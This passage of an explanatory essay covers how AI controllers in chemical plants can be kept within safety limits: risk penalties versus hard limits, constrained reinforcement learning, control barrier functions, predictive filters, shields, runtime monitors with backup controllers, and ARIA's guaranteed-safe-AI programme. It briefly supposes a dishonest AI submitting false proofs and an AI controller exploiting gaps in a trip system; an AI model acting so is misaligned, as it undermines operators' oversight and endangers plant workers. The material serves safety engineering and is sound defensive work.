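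British regulators use a price for moderate risks and a limit for higher ones. Their practice supports the claim that explicit prices are workable in hazardous industries, but it doesn't support a controller that has only a price and no limit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the same legal test to uses of AI that affect health and safety at work.

### A penalty for each trip

The simplest way to price danger in reinforcement learning is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a bad event happens. If r is the hour's earnings and c is 1 in an hour with a trip and 0 otherwise, the controller maximises the expected value of r − λc, where λ is the penalty. Trips are not forbidden, so the controller will risk one whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

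For the example reactor at setpoint s, the expected hourly score is

10,000 + 100(s − 190) − λ[1 − Φ((200 − s)/2)].

The best setpoint is where one more degree adds as much to earnings as it adds to expected penalties. Setting the derivative to zero gives this first-order condition:

100 = (λ/2) φ((200 − s)/2),

where φ is the standard normal density. A penalty of €100,000 makes φ equal to 0.002, which puts the trip temperature 3.25 standard deviations above the setpoint. The setpoint is then about 193.5 °C, and the reactor trips about 5 times a year.

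That penalty is too low even on commercial grounds, because each trip costs the owner €240,000 in lost production. Charging the full amount lowers the setpoint to 193.0 °C and the number of trips to about 1.9 a year. An error of half a degree here more than doubles the number of trips.

The value of an extra degree also changes with the market. The table compares two fixed penalties with a limit of one trip a year. Each entry gives the best setpoint and the expected number of trips in a year of continuous running.

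| Rule | A degree earns €10 an hour | €100 an hour | €200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of €100,000 per trip | 192.2 °C, 0.4 trips | 193.5 °C, 5.0 trips | 193.9 °C, 10.6 trips |
| Penalty of €240,000 per trip | 191.8 °C, 0.2 trips | 193.0 °C, 1.9 trips | 193.4 °C, 4.1 trips |
| At most one trip a year | 192.6 °C, 1 trip | 192.6 °C, 1 trip | 192.6 °C, 1 trip |

When a degree becomes twice as valuable, the number of trips slightly more than doubles under the fixed penalties, while the limit keeps the setpoint where it was. People who want guarantees object to incentives because they make the plant more dangerous when sales are good.

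The penalty works better in the left-hand column, where extra heat adds almost no profit. The €240,000 penalty reduces trips to about one in six years. A controller that has only the limit keeps running at 192.6 °C and uses its whole allowance of trips to earn a few extra euros an hour.

Tying the penalty to the product's price also removes part of the problem in the right-hand column. When the price doubles, the production lost in a trip is worth twice as much, so a penalty based on lost production doubles too and the setpoint doesn't change. The value of preventing an injury doesn't rise with the product's price, so the part of the penalty that covers injuries has less influence on the setpoint when the price is high.

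### From a limit to a price

Lost production has a market value, but a designer has to choose how heavily to weight injuries, and can't tell even from a well-chosen weight how often the plant will trip. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem. They instead start from a limit and let the algorithm find the weights.

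Their framework is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a plant by its possible states, the available actions, and the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost c for undesirable events and asks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, γ is the discount factor, and d is the most cost the designer will accept. Writing R(π) for the expected reward and C(π) for the expected cost, the Lagrangian combines them into one score:

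L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

For a fixed multiplier λ, this is the penalty method again, because λd is a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ. It raises λ if the cost exceeds d and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under d.

Suppose the limit for the example reactor is one trip a year and the algorithm starts with λ = €100,000. Under the best policy at that price, the reactor trips five times a year, so λ rises. It settles at about €446,000, where the best setpoint is 192.6 °C and the reactor trips once a year. This final multiplier is the limit's marginal cost to the owner. Allowing 1.1 trips a year instead of one would earn a little over €40,000 more.

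This supports the claim that every limit implies a price. The claim holds generally only if, for each limit, some price reproduces the best result available under it, and in many optimisation problems no price does. For any λ, the maximum of L is at least the best reward within the limit, because the second term never lowers the score of a policy that respects the limit. The duality gap is the lowest of these upper bounds minus that best reward. If the gap is positive, no fixed price reproduces the constrained solution.

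Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes when rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit. Their proof describes a policy by how much discounted time the process spends in each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are weighted sums of these times. For any two policies, there is a third whose times are an average of theirs, and its reward and cost are the same average. The curve of best reward against permitted cost is therefore concave, and every point on it has a tangent whose slope is the price, so setting weights traces out the same curve as setting limits.

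The theorem covers all possible policies, including random ones. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if the network can closely approximate any policy, though the bound on the gap loosens as the discount factor approaches 1. The result also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a probability can lie anywhere in a range and the designer plans for the worst case. The gap is positive in that example, and it closes when the range shrinks to a single value. Engineers rarely know a plant's probabilities exactly, so this assumption limits the theorem's use in practice.

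### Where fixed weights fail

A zero gap means that some price gives the right score. It doesn't mean that a controller trained at that price will behave correctly.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a three-location monitoring task. From the base, the agent must move to site 1 or site 2. From either site, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time at each location.

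Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each hour at the base and λ₁ or λ₂ for each hour at the corresponding site. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two sites combined. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays at that site forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so maximizing reward does not identify the correct one.

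The example reactor behaves the same way if its controller can choose only 192 °C or 194 °C. It trips about 0.28 times a year at the lower setpoint and 11.8 times at the higher one. The most profitable way to average one trip a year is to run at 194 °C about 6% of the time. But the controller always chooses 192 °C when the penalty is above roughly €152,000 and 194 °C when it is below. At exactly that penalty the two setpoints score equally, so no penalty makes the controller choose the 6% mixture, even though the duality gap is zero.

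The original reactor did not have this problem because its setpoint could take any value and each penalty had a single best solution. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be widespread because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained problem often needs a random one. Both can be optimal under the same penalty only if several policies tie.

Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multipliers while the controller operates. The policy takes the current multipliers as inputs alongside the state of the process. When the agent has spent less than the required share of its time at site 1, λ₁ rises until the agent goes there, then falls. They prove that the resulting behaviour meets the limits in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. The counterexample therefore counts against fixed multipliers but not adjustable ones.

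One drawback of an adjustable penalty in a reactor, though, is that a long period without trips would lower it, so the controller would run hotter until a trip pushed it back up. The yearly average would stay on target because the trip-free period offsets the riskier running that follows.

### Limits that hold on average

A constrained Markov decision process limits the expected cost over time, but particular periods can be much worse than the average. The two-setpoint reactor could spend its 6% of time at 194 °C in a single 23-day campaign. It would still average one trip a year, but the chance of a trip during those 23 days would be about 50%. In the monitoring experiment, the agent's time at site 1 averaged the required third, although no single run of ten steps met the requirement exactly. Such variation is harmless in a patrol, but an average limit is much less reassuring for pressure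 in a vessel, because a single period of high pressure could burst it.

Discounting weakens the limit further. With hourly steps and γ = 0.999, a trip a year from now counts less than 1/5,000 as much as a trip today.

Process engineers often ask for a stricter guarantee. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, argue that penalties and constrained Markov decision processes enforce limits only in expectation, which they consider insufficient for chemical and biochemical processes. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, say the same of most engineering systems. They write the requirement separately for each time step, so that the process must be within its limits at step t with probability at least 1 − δₜ.

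Even a limit on the risk at each step can allow a large risk over a long run. If the reactor has a 99.99% chance of avoiding a trip in each hour, its chance of a trip-free year is 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 42%. Pan and colleagues therefore limit the joint probability, the chance that every limit holds at every step of a batch. For a 95% chance of a trip-free year, the example reactor would have to run at about 191.2 °C, compared with 192.6 °C for an average of one trip a year.

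To meet a joint limit, Pan and colleagues train one neural network to predict the value of each action and others to predict the worst violation still to come. The controller picks the most valuable action whose predicted violation stays below zero by a set margin. Repeated simulations are used to estimate how often the process breaks a limit, and a root-finding method adjusts the margins until that frequency is acceptable. The resulting probability applies to a real plant only as far as the simulator is accurate.

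A strict enough average limit can also guarantee a joint one. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) uses this approach to keep a system inside a safe set up to a chosen time T. Any violation by T adds at least γᵀ to the discounted cost, so if the expected discounted cost is no more than δγᵀ, the chance of any violation by T is no more than δ. For a year of hourly steps with γ = 0.999 and δ = 5%, this would require a trip rate about 750 times lower than the 5% target needs. The method can still use the mathematics of prices, but over long periods it can greatly reduce performance.

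### Learning what a trip costs

A limit on the finished policy doesn't protect the plant while the controller is learning. Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain distinguish learning a safe policy from staying safe while learning it, and note that constrained reinforcement learning by itself achieves only the first.

A controller that learns purely from experience finds out about a penalty by incurring it. At 193.5 °C the example reactor trips five times a year, so estimating that rate to within about 20% takes about 25 trips, or five years of running. At one trip a year, it would take 25 years. No owner could accept learning about explosions this way, so the estimate of their rate has to come from a model of the plant.

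Pan and colleagues therefore start training in a simulator, or by imitating an existing controller, and only then continue on the real plant. Bloor and colleagues treat safety during learning as a separate field of research, in which the limits must hold along every path the process takes. One way to enforce this is a safety filter, which replaces actions it cannot show to be safe.

### When a limit beats a price

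"Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, compares the two instruments for a regulator who must fix either a price or a quantity before knowing what compliance will cost. The firm learns the cost later and responds to it. A plant designer choosing between a penalty and a limit is in a similar position, because the controller will run under product prices the designer can't foresee.

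Let c be the rate at which the cost of each further unit of safety rises, b the rate at which its benefit falls, and σ² the variance of the unforeseen shift in cost. Treating both curves as straight lines, Weitzman found that the expected advantage of a price over a limit is

σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

A price is better when c is larger than b, because the firm can save money when safety is expensive without doing much extra harm. When b is larger, a small shortfall in safety does a lot of damage, so a limit is better.

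For the example reactor, a unit of safety is one trip fewer per year. If every trip costs €240,000, preventing one always has the same benefit, so b is zero and the price is better than the limit. The extra trips that occur under a fixed penalty when heat is valuable are then worth their cost. But repeated shutdowns might strain a weld, so that the tenth trip of a year does far more damage than the first. Near two trips a year, the cost of avoiding one more trip rises by about €115,000 with each trip avoided. The limit is better if the harm per trip rises by more than that with each additional trip. This is an approximation, because a change in the product's price rescales the whole cost curve, whereas Weitzman's formula assumes that the curve shifts up or down.

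The case for a limit is stronger for temperature itself. At T2 Laboratories, a hot batch was only a few degrees below the temperature at which the second reaction started. A penalty set slightly too low could let the controller heat a reactor past that point, and the money saved by running hotter would be trivial compared with the damage.

Weitzman's formula also weakens the common argument that limits are better because nobody knows the true price of an accident. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula, because a designer who misjudges the harm will also set the limit wrongly. That uncertainty matters only when the harm and the cost of caution are correlated. If high product prices lead an owner to postpone maintenance, for example, the plant becomes more dangerous just when caution is most expensive, and that favours a limit.

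## The case for proving the controller safe

A limit protects a plant only if the controller keeps to it, and testing whether it does is slow. For the example reactor, a single statistical test of the trip rate would take more than three years. Some researchers therefore hold that an AI system should act in a plant only if its designers can supply an argument, which others can check, that the limits will hold.

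Dalrymple makes the general case for this view in ARIA's original thesis. Testing an AI system on a finite list of questions may reveal a fault, but a clean result gives little confidence about other questions. Red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke the worst possible output, has the same limitation. Dalrymple would prefer an upper bound on the probability of harm that holds for an infinite family of starting conditions.

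Industrial processes suit safety proofs better than most uses of AI do. One inequality can cover the infinitely many values a reactor's temperature can take, and engineers have already written many of a plant's limits as numbers.

### Invariant sets

A plant can be within its limits and still be certain to break them later, so a proof has to work with a smaller set of states. Engineers use a control invariant set, from which some permitted action always keeps the plant inside the set. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, give the standard definition. Let X be the set of states within the limits, U the set of permitted actions and f a model that gives the next state. A set R inside X is control invariant if

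for every state x in R, there is an action u in U such that f(x, u) is in R.

A plant that starts in R can stay there forever, because every state in R has an action that leads to another state in R. Lamport's proof about the buffer uses the same kind of induction. When disturbances such as a change in the feed can take any value in a known range, engineers need a robust invariant set, in which every state has an action that keeps the plant in the set whatever value the disturbances take.

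The invariant set can be smaller than the range the limits allow, as in the reactor whose temperature runs away from a balance point of 192 °C. Its deviation x from that point doubles every ten minutes, so it grows by about 0.069x a minute. If full cooling can lower the temperature by at most 0.3 °C a minute, it can keep a deviation of up to 4.3 °C from growing, so the top of the invariant set is 196.3 °C. At 197 °C the reactor is still within its limit of 200 °C, but the temperature keeps rising even at full cooling and passes the limit about 25 minutes later. If the cooling were twice as strong, the set would include every temperature between the balance point and 200 °C.

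Engineers who know an invariant set can put a safety filter between the AI and the plant, so they don't have to prove anything about the AI itself. The filter only has to ensure that each action leaves the plant in the set. The AI can be a neural network of any size, and its developers can retrain it without repeating the safety proof. Control barrier functions, predictive safety filters and shields carry out this check in different ways.

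### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind, and Ames and colleagues reviewed it in *Control Barrier Functions: Theory and Applications* (2019). It needs a model of the form dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u, in which the action u enters linearly. The condition, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives it for its filter, is

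∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, and α, the barrier rate, is a positive number the designer chooses. At every state, at least one permitted action must satisfy the inequality. The filter picks the permitted action that satisfies it and is closest to the requested one, so a request that already satisfies the inequality goes through unchanged.

h may fall quickly far from the edge, but it must not fall once it reaches zero at the edge. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) connects this requirement with Nagumo's theorem, under which a process stays in a set if it never moves outward at the edge.

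Consider a tank with a maximum level of 10 m and no outflow. The AI chooses how fast the level L rises, so dL/dt = u, and the distance to the limit is h = 10 − L. Since h falls exactly as fast as the level rises, the condition becomes

u ≤ α(10 − L).

Suppose the barrier rate is 0.5 per hour. At 9 m, which is 1 m below the limit, the filter allows a rise of up to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 m/h, so it cuts a requested 2 m/h to 0.5 m/h. At 5 m it allows up to 2.5 m/h and passes the same request unchanged.

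If the AI keeps requesting a rise of 2 m/h from a level of 5 m, the filter first intervenes at 6 m, after half an hour. After that, the distance to 10 m shrinks by about 39% an hour. The level reaches 9 m after 3.3 hours, passes 9.9 m after about 7.9 hours and never reaches 10 m. Without the filter, the tank would overflow after 2.5 hours.

A barrier rate of 2 per hour would let the tank fill at full speed up to 9 m but leave less time for corrections. A filter that recalculated only once an hour would allow 2 m/h at 9 m, and the level would reach 11 m by the next calculation. The proof assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but in this tank a digital filter gives the same protection if the barrier rate multiplied by the time between calculations is no more than 1.

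Sometimes no action can meet the condition. Suppose the inlet valve leaks when closed, so the level rises by at least 0.1 m/h whatever the AI does. Above 9.8 m, the filter allows only a slower rise than that, so no valve position meets the condition. Every starting level eventually leads to an overflow, so the tank has no invariant set until someone adds a drain.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict between safety conditions and the limits of valves and other actuators. It derives tests that identify in advance a region where the filter will always have an allowable action. The tests apply to linear systems, and the paper's examples are an aircraft and a double integrator (a mass pushed along a line by a force). Reaction rates rise steeply and nonlinearly with temperature, so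 the results don't carry over directly to a reactor.

The designer must also choose h so that its safe set is invariant, and basing h on the operating limit alone may not ensure this. For the reactor with limited cooling, h = 200 − T would fail because near 200 °C no permitted action satisfies the condition. The designer would have to use h = 196.3 − T, and finding that figure requires the same analysis as finding the invariant set.

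### Predictive safety filters

In *A Predictive Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control of Constrained Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger reduce this preparatory work by adapting model predictive control. Their filter needs only a small invariant set that engineers already know, such as the states close to a stable operating point. For each requested action, it looks for a plan that starts with that action, stays within every limit and ends in the known set. If u₀, …, u_{N−1} are the planned actions and x₀, …, x_N the predicted states, the filter solves

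minimise ‖u₀ − u_requested‖² subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), every x_k within the limits, every u_k permitted, and x_N in the safe set.

The filter applies u₀ and stores the rest of the plan. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, it applies the next action from the stored plan. The plant therefore always has a route to the safe set, provided the filter found a plan at the start and the model is accurate. To allow for model error, the filter tightens the limits on the predicted states. Wabersich and Zeilinger use a model learned from data, with an error range that depends on the state and the action.

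Suppose the tank's inlet valve closes slowly, so that it can reduce the rise by at most 1 m/h between filter runs, which are 15 minutes apart. The safe set consists of all levels up to 10 m with the inlet closed. If the controller requests a rise of 2 m/h at 9 m, the level reaches 9.5 m after 15 minutes and 9.75 m after another 15 minutes at 1 m/h, when the inlet closes. The filter therefore allows the request, although the barrier function would have cut it to 0.5 m/h. At 9.5 m, the same request would make the tank overflow while the valve was closing, so the filter cuts it to 1.5 m/h, and the level stops at exactly 10 m.

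At 9 m, the predictive filter allowed four times as much flow as the barrier function because it calculated how quickly the flow could stop, whereas the barrier function applied a fixed rule about distance. But a plan that ends exactly at the limit leaves no margin for error, which a real tank would need. The filter must also solve its optimisation problem before each deadline.

### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for learning systems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A shield uses a finite model, in which the plant is always in one of a limited number of states and each action has one or more possible next states. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what may happen over time. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the most harmful move available.

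To find the safe states, the algorithm first removes every state that breaks the requirement. It then removes every state from which every available action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to remove. The remaining states form a robust invariant set of the finite model. While the plant runs, the shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in that set. It can either give the AI a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the AI has chosen it.

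Suppose the tank's level is recorded in whole metres, and an open inlet raises it by 1 or 2 m an hour. To protect the pump, the inlet must stay open for two hours once it opens. With the inlet open and an hour still to run, a level of 9 m is within the limit, but the algorithm removes that state because the level could reach 11 m. At 7 m with the inlet closed, the shield blocks opening it because that could lead to the removed state an hour later. At 6 m, the shield allows the inlet to open because the level can reach at most 10 m after two hours.

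A shield can help during training as well as afterwards. Dalrymple notes that if the shield removes actions the verifier would reject, the learning system wastes no trials on them. The shield also addresses the problem that a controller otherwise learns about a penalty by incurring it.

The three methods divide their calculations differently between design and operation.

| Filter | Model | Work before operation | Work at each step |
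|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Rates of change, with the action entering linearly | Find a valid function h | Solve a small optimisation problem |
| Predictive safety filter | Forecast over several steps, with bounds on its error | Find a small safe set | Plan a route to that set |
| Shield | Finite list of states and transitions | Examine all the states | Look up the allowed actions |

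The preparatory work is much harder for larger plants. A finite model that divides each variable into 100 bands has 10,000 states with two variables and 10²⁰ with ten. Bloor and colleagues point out that a single distillation column may have hundreds of state variables. A predictive filter avoids listing states, but the optimisation problem it solves at every step grows with the plant. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* develops a framework for building controllers from components to address the problem of scale.

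### A simulated reactor with an invariant set

Bo and colleagues tested an invariant set on a simulated 100-litre chemical reactor in which the reaction produces heat. The controller sets the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 kelvin (K). It has to keep the reactor between 345 and 355 K and the reactant concentration between 0 and 1 mole per litre.

They calculated the largest invariant set with an algorithm that represents the possible states as a graph. The set covers the whole permitted temperature range but only part of the concentration range, because the coolant cannot keep the reactor below its upper temperature limit when the concentration is too high. According to the equations of their model, the coldest coolant only just stops the temperature from rising at 350 K and about 0.65 moles per litre. At 0.8 moles per litre, the temperature rises by about 31 K a minute even with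 that coolant, and the reactor passes its upper limit within about ten seconds.

Every simulated training run began inside the set. The controller earned 10,000 points for each step that ended inside it and lost 1,000 for each step that did not. If an action led outside, the simulation returned to the previous state for another attempt. Bo and colleagues trained 20 controllers on 10,000 runs of 200 steps each. They then tested every controller without a filter on 10,000 further runs and counted a run as a failure if the reactor left the set.

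On average, the controllers failed in 8.42% of runs. The best failed in 0.02% and the worst in 13.90%, although all 20 were trained the same way. Controllers that trained without the set failed in 34.30% of runs. With five times as much training, they still failed in 14.58%, compared with 4.84% for controllers that had the set.

The comparison somewhat favours the set-based controller, because the other controllers were rewarded for staying within the physical limits, while the test measured whether they stayed within the largest invariant set, which is stricter. The stricter test is still reasonable, because once the reactor leaves that set, no controller can keep it within the limits indefinitely.

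No plant owner would accept an 8% failure rate, so Bo and colleagues added what they call a safety supervisor. It uses the model to predict the state each action will lead to, and passes the action if that state is inside the set. Otherwise, the controller retrains on the spot and proposes another action. If it still has no safe action after a fixed number of attempts, the supervisor takes one from a backup table.

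With the supervisor, one of the 20 controllers kept the reactor inside the set in all 10,000 runs. The retraining also reduced the controller's failure rate without the supervisor from 7.91% to 0.02%.

A second experiment added random disturbances of up to 0.1 moles per litre and 2 K. Bo and colleagues calculated a smaller, robust set, and the supervisor calculated the worst disturbance that could follow each action. The reactor again never left the set in 10,000 runs. When the supervisor used the ordinary prediction instead of the worst case, 28 runs failed. Each worst-case calculation took about 0.2 seconds and each round of retraining about 2 seconds, which fits within the 6 seconds between control actions.

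At 6 seconds a step, the 10,000 runs represent about 3,300 hours of operation. A test of that length without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that failures happen less than once every 46 days or so. The proof supports the much stronger claim that the reactor never leaves the set, as long as the model and the range of disturbances are right.

The proof, however, assumes that the controller can make unlimited attempts at each step, while the reactor's schedule allows only about two rounds of retraining. In operation, the guarantee therefore depends on the backup table containing a safe action for every state in which retraining fails. Bo and colleagues suggest filling the table using another stabilising controller, random search or the calculation of the set itself. They also found that their controllers settled far from the most profitable operating point.

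Much recent work on learning in process control combines a learned controller with an established one but doesn't include a proof for the whole system. The 2025 survey by Bloor and colleagues describes a two-layer design in which a learning system chooses an economic schedule and a model predictive controller below it enforces the constraints. Another design builds the PID rule into the neural network. Bloor and colleagues see a need for such combinations because standard reinforcement learning doesn't provide stability by itself.

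Some of these combinations would complicate a proof. In one example from the survey, a learning system continually updates the parameters of a model predictive controller as a catalyst loses activity. The updates make the forecasts more accurate, but an invariant set calculated for the old parameters may no longer be invariant for the new ones. Engineers would have to recalculate the set after each update or prove in advance that the set is invariant for every parameter value the learning system can produce.

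### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, extends this way of reasoning to AI systems in general. It defines a family of methods with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
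- The verifier provides a proof certificate, which other people can audit, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

For the tank with the barrier function, the world model is dL/dt = u and the specification is that L never exceeds 10 m. The certificate is the function h = 10 − L and the inequality u ≤ 0.5(10 − L). An auditor can check it with a few lines of algebra, without knowing how anyone found h or how the AI works.

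Certificates are often much harder to find than to check. Ammann expects that direct proofs about a neural network controlling something like a power grid will sometimes be infeasible. She proposes that AI systems search for certificates, some of which would be neural networks, while a small trusted program checks the results. A faulty or dishonest AI could fail to find a proof, but it could not get a false one accepted unless the checker had a fault.

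The methods differ in how much they guarantee. The most demanding guarantee in Dalrymple's thesis is a sound upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification, with a proof certificate. The thesis also allows estimates with a known error after a finite amount of computing, and searches for the worst case, even though they may miss it. A later revision added some estimates whose accuracy is guaranteed only as the amount of computing approaches infinity. Such an estimate may be useful to an engineer, but it doesn't give a plant a limit that holds with a stated probability.

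How long a guarantee lasts also matters. An invariant set keeps a plant within its limits indefinitely, whereas Dalrymple's thesis aims for controllers with guarantees over a finite period. Risk adds up over a long run under a finite guarantee, as it does under a limit on hourly risk.

Dalrymple designed the research programme around three possible objections: that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a specification would not be economically competitive, and that companies would choose mainstream AI anyway. The first objection is weaker in a chemical plant than in most other places, since a maximum pressure is already a formal specification. It still applies to the world model, which has to include every important way the pressure can rise. A proof based on a model of T2's reactor that left out the second reaction could have been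 valid, but it would not have prevented the explosion.

If AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on what no proof can check. Ammann says trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme funds tools that look for unusual cases and hidden assumptions, so that a small human team can review the work of many AI agents.

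### Main controller, monitor and backup

For closed-loop control, Ammann describes a system with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. Its designers would certify the combined system's behaviour against specifications for safety, robustness and performance. The main controller can be a complex AI system that nobody has verified on its own.

In the tank with the slow valve, the main controller might request a rise of 2 m/h. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still close the inlet in time after another 15 minutes at that rate. If so, the monitor allows the request. If not, the backup takes over and closes the inlet at a fixed speed. The proof must show that this handover meets Winther and Fredriksen's conditions for returning control to an old controller. Bo and colleagues' supervisor has much the same structure but uses the backup table instead of a backup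 controller.

Checking during operation can make a proof possible where checking in advance would take too long. Dalrymple points out that the computing needed to verify every possible case beforehand may grow exponentially. A monitor has to check only the plant's current state, but it must finish before the next action is due.

The monitor can also compare the sensor readings with the world model. If the level keeps rising by 0.1 m/h after the inlet has closed, the tank no longer behaves as the model predicts, so the certificate no longer applies. Dalrymple wants monitors to detect such differences before they become dangerous, even when designers have already verified the controller. The backup needs to work under a wider range of conditions than the main controller, because it may take over when the model is wrong.

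### ARIA's change of course

ARIA originally intended to demonstrate AI with safety guarantees in physical systems. Its £59 million programme began in 2024, and that August Dalrymple's call for proposals offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilot work on applications. Possible fields included chemical process operations, water treatment and the bioreactors that produce vaccines and drugs. A second phase would have given roughly £8 million to two to four teams. The stretch goal was for an operator to be using the technology in day-to-day work by 2028.

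The call gave software verification a low priority. Dalrymple thought it was highly suitable for a simplified version of the method, but he believed the AI community already saw it as possible and valuable. ARIA wanted to show something new in physical systems.

ARIA changed the plan in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped the selection for its main machine-learning award. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon appear without it. He had already considered it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work towards the mathematical tools that AI systems would use to write and check proofs.

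According to the page on Dalrymple's programme, ARIA then dropped the planned second call for physical applications and moved the main focus of its applications work to cybersecurity. It gave the pace of AI development as the reason. ARIA had hoped the programme would show that powerful AI could reach users through guarded systems instead of general chat services, but companies had already made such AI openly available. The existing pilot projects would run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few of them.

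Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in the revised thesis of May 2026. Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and because earlier work suggests that proofs can succeed there. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple had given another reason in the interview, that results arrive much faster in information technology than in other fields. Industrial process control remains a possible application, alongside medical devices and water systems, but the thesis sets no date for it. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

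ARIA cancelled the relevant phase before any team could attempt a full demonstration, and it gave AI progress and urgency as its reasons, so the cancellation is not evidence that proofs fail in chemical plants. But a major public effort to test the idea in physical systems has shifted to a field where conditions are easier, since a program's specification can describe exactly what its instructions do, while a reactor model always leaves something out.

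ARIA reports no demonstration at a working plant in its published plans or programme pages. It asked teams in the pilot phase to collect requirements, draft models by hand and prepare test problems, so they were unlikely to produce one. The programme's later call for proposals covers only security software. HASH, a company in Dalrymple's programme, said in May 2026 that it was working with industrial firms on applications in chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains and manufacturing, with the aim of developing, testing and deploying the technology in the real world, but it gave no results. Bo and colleagues ran their reactor experiments entirely in simulation.

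## The case for guarding the plant and leaving the AI unproven

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue that designers should rely on a plant's existing safety equipment and, where they can, stop trying to prove that the AI is safe. They distinguish "safe AI", which people can trust on its own, from "safe use of AI", in which the rest of the system keeps people safe even when the AI is wrong. In a plant with an independent safety system, most of the AI's mistakes would end in a shutdown, and the plant would lose only production.

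### Why proof would limit the AI

AI is software, so an AI with a safety-critical job needs as much assurance as any other safety-critical software. Winther and Fredriksen argue that testing can't provide that assurance, and cite two papers from 1993 on the limits of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the example reactor trips no more than once in 100,000 hours, its engineers would have to run it for about 34 years without a trip.

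That leaves three options, and each restricts the AI. Designers can limit themselves to techniques they know how to verify, which rules out most large neural networks. They can control how the model changes during training, but they can't be sure their rules are complete, so they have to be cautious and the model learns less. Or they can have a monitor check each output and discard those that fail. The monitor will also discard good outputs that it is too simple to recognise, which limits how well the AI can perform.

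Winther and Fredriksen don't measure how much performance any of these options loses. Their argument is also weaker against a safety filter, because a filter leaves the AI unproven too. But a filter needs an accurate model of the plant, while a trip needs only a measurement and a threshold.

They illustrate their alternative with a car. Adaptive cruise control can use AI to drive smoothly because a separate collision-avoidance function, using radar or lidar and simple rules, brakes if the car gets too close to another. A mistake by the cruise control then causes some unnecessary braking. This works only if simple rules can prevent collisions, which is doubtful on a busy road. The approach suits a reactor better because the dangerous quantity is often a temperature or pressure that an ordinary instrument can measure.

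### AI with an independent safety function

In the first of Winther and Fredriksen's two architectures, the plant already has a working control system and a separate safety function that engineers have verified. The designer adds only the AI and a monitor. In every control cycle, the monitor checks the state of the plant and selects either the AI or the old controller for the next cycle. Because the monitor checks the AI's effect on the plant and not its commands, the AI can do things the old controller never would, as long as the plant stays within bounds.

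The monitor here is meant to prevent unnecessary trips. If it fails, the safety function still shuts the plant down, so the safety argument changes very little. Engineers already had to show that the safety function was adequate and independent of the control system, and now they must also show that it is independent of the AI and the monitor. Since none of this depends on how the AI works, Winther and Fredriksen conclude that the AI could even keep learning while it runs the plant.

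This argument leaves out how often the AI triggers the safety function and which hazards that function covers. Winther and Fredriksen assume that the old controller doesn't trigger it more often than is acceptable, but an AI that pushes the plant harder may do so, which raises the risk even though the safety function is unchanged. The function also covers only the hazards its designers thought of. An AI might learn to run the example reactor at 185 °C with a faster feed. The temperature would stay far below the trip point while unreacted material built up in the vessel, and a trip that closes the feed valve would come too late to stop that material from reacting.

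### AI without an independent safety function

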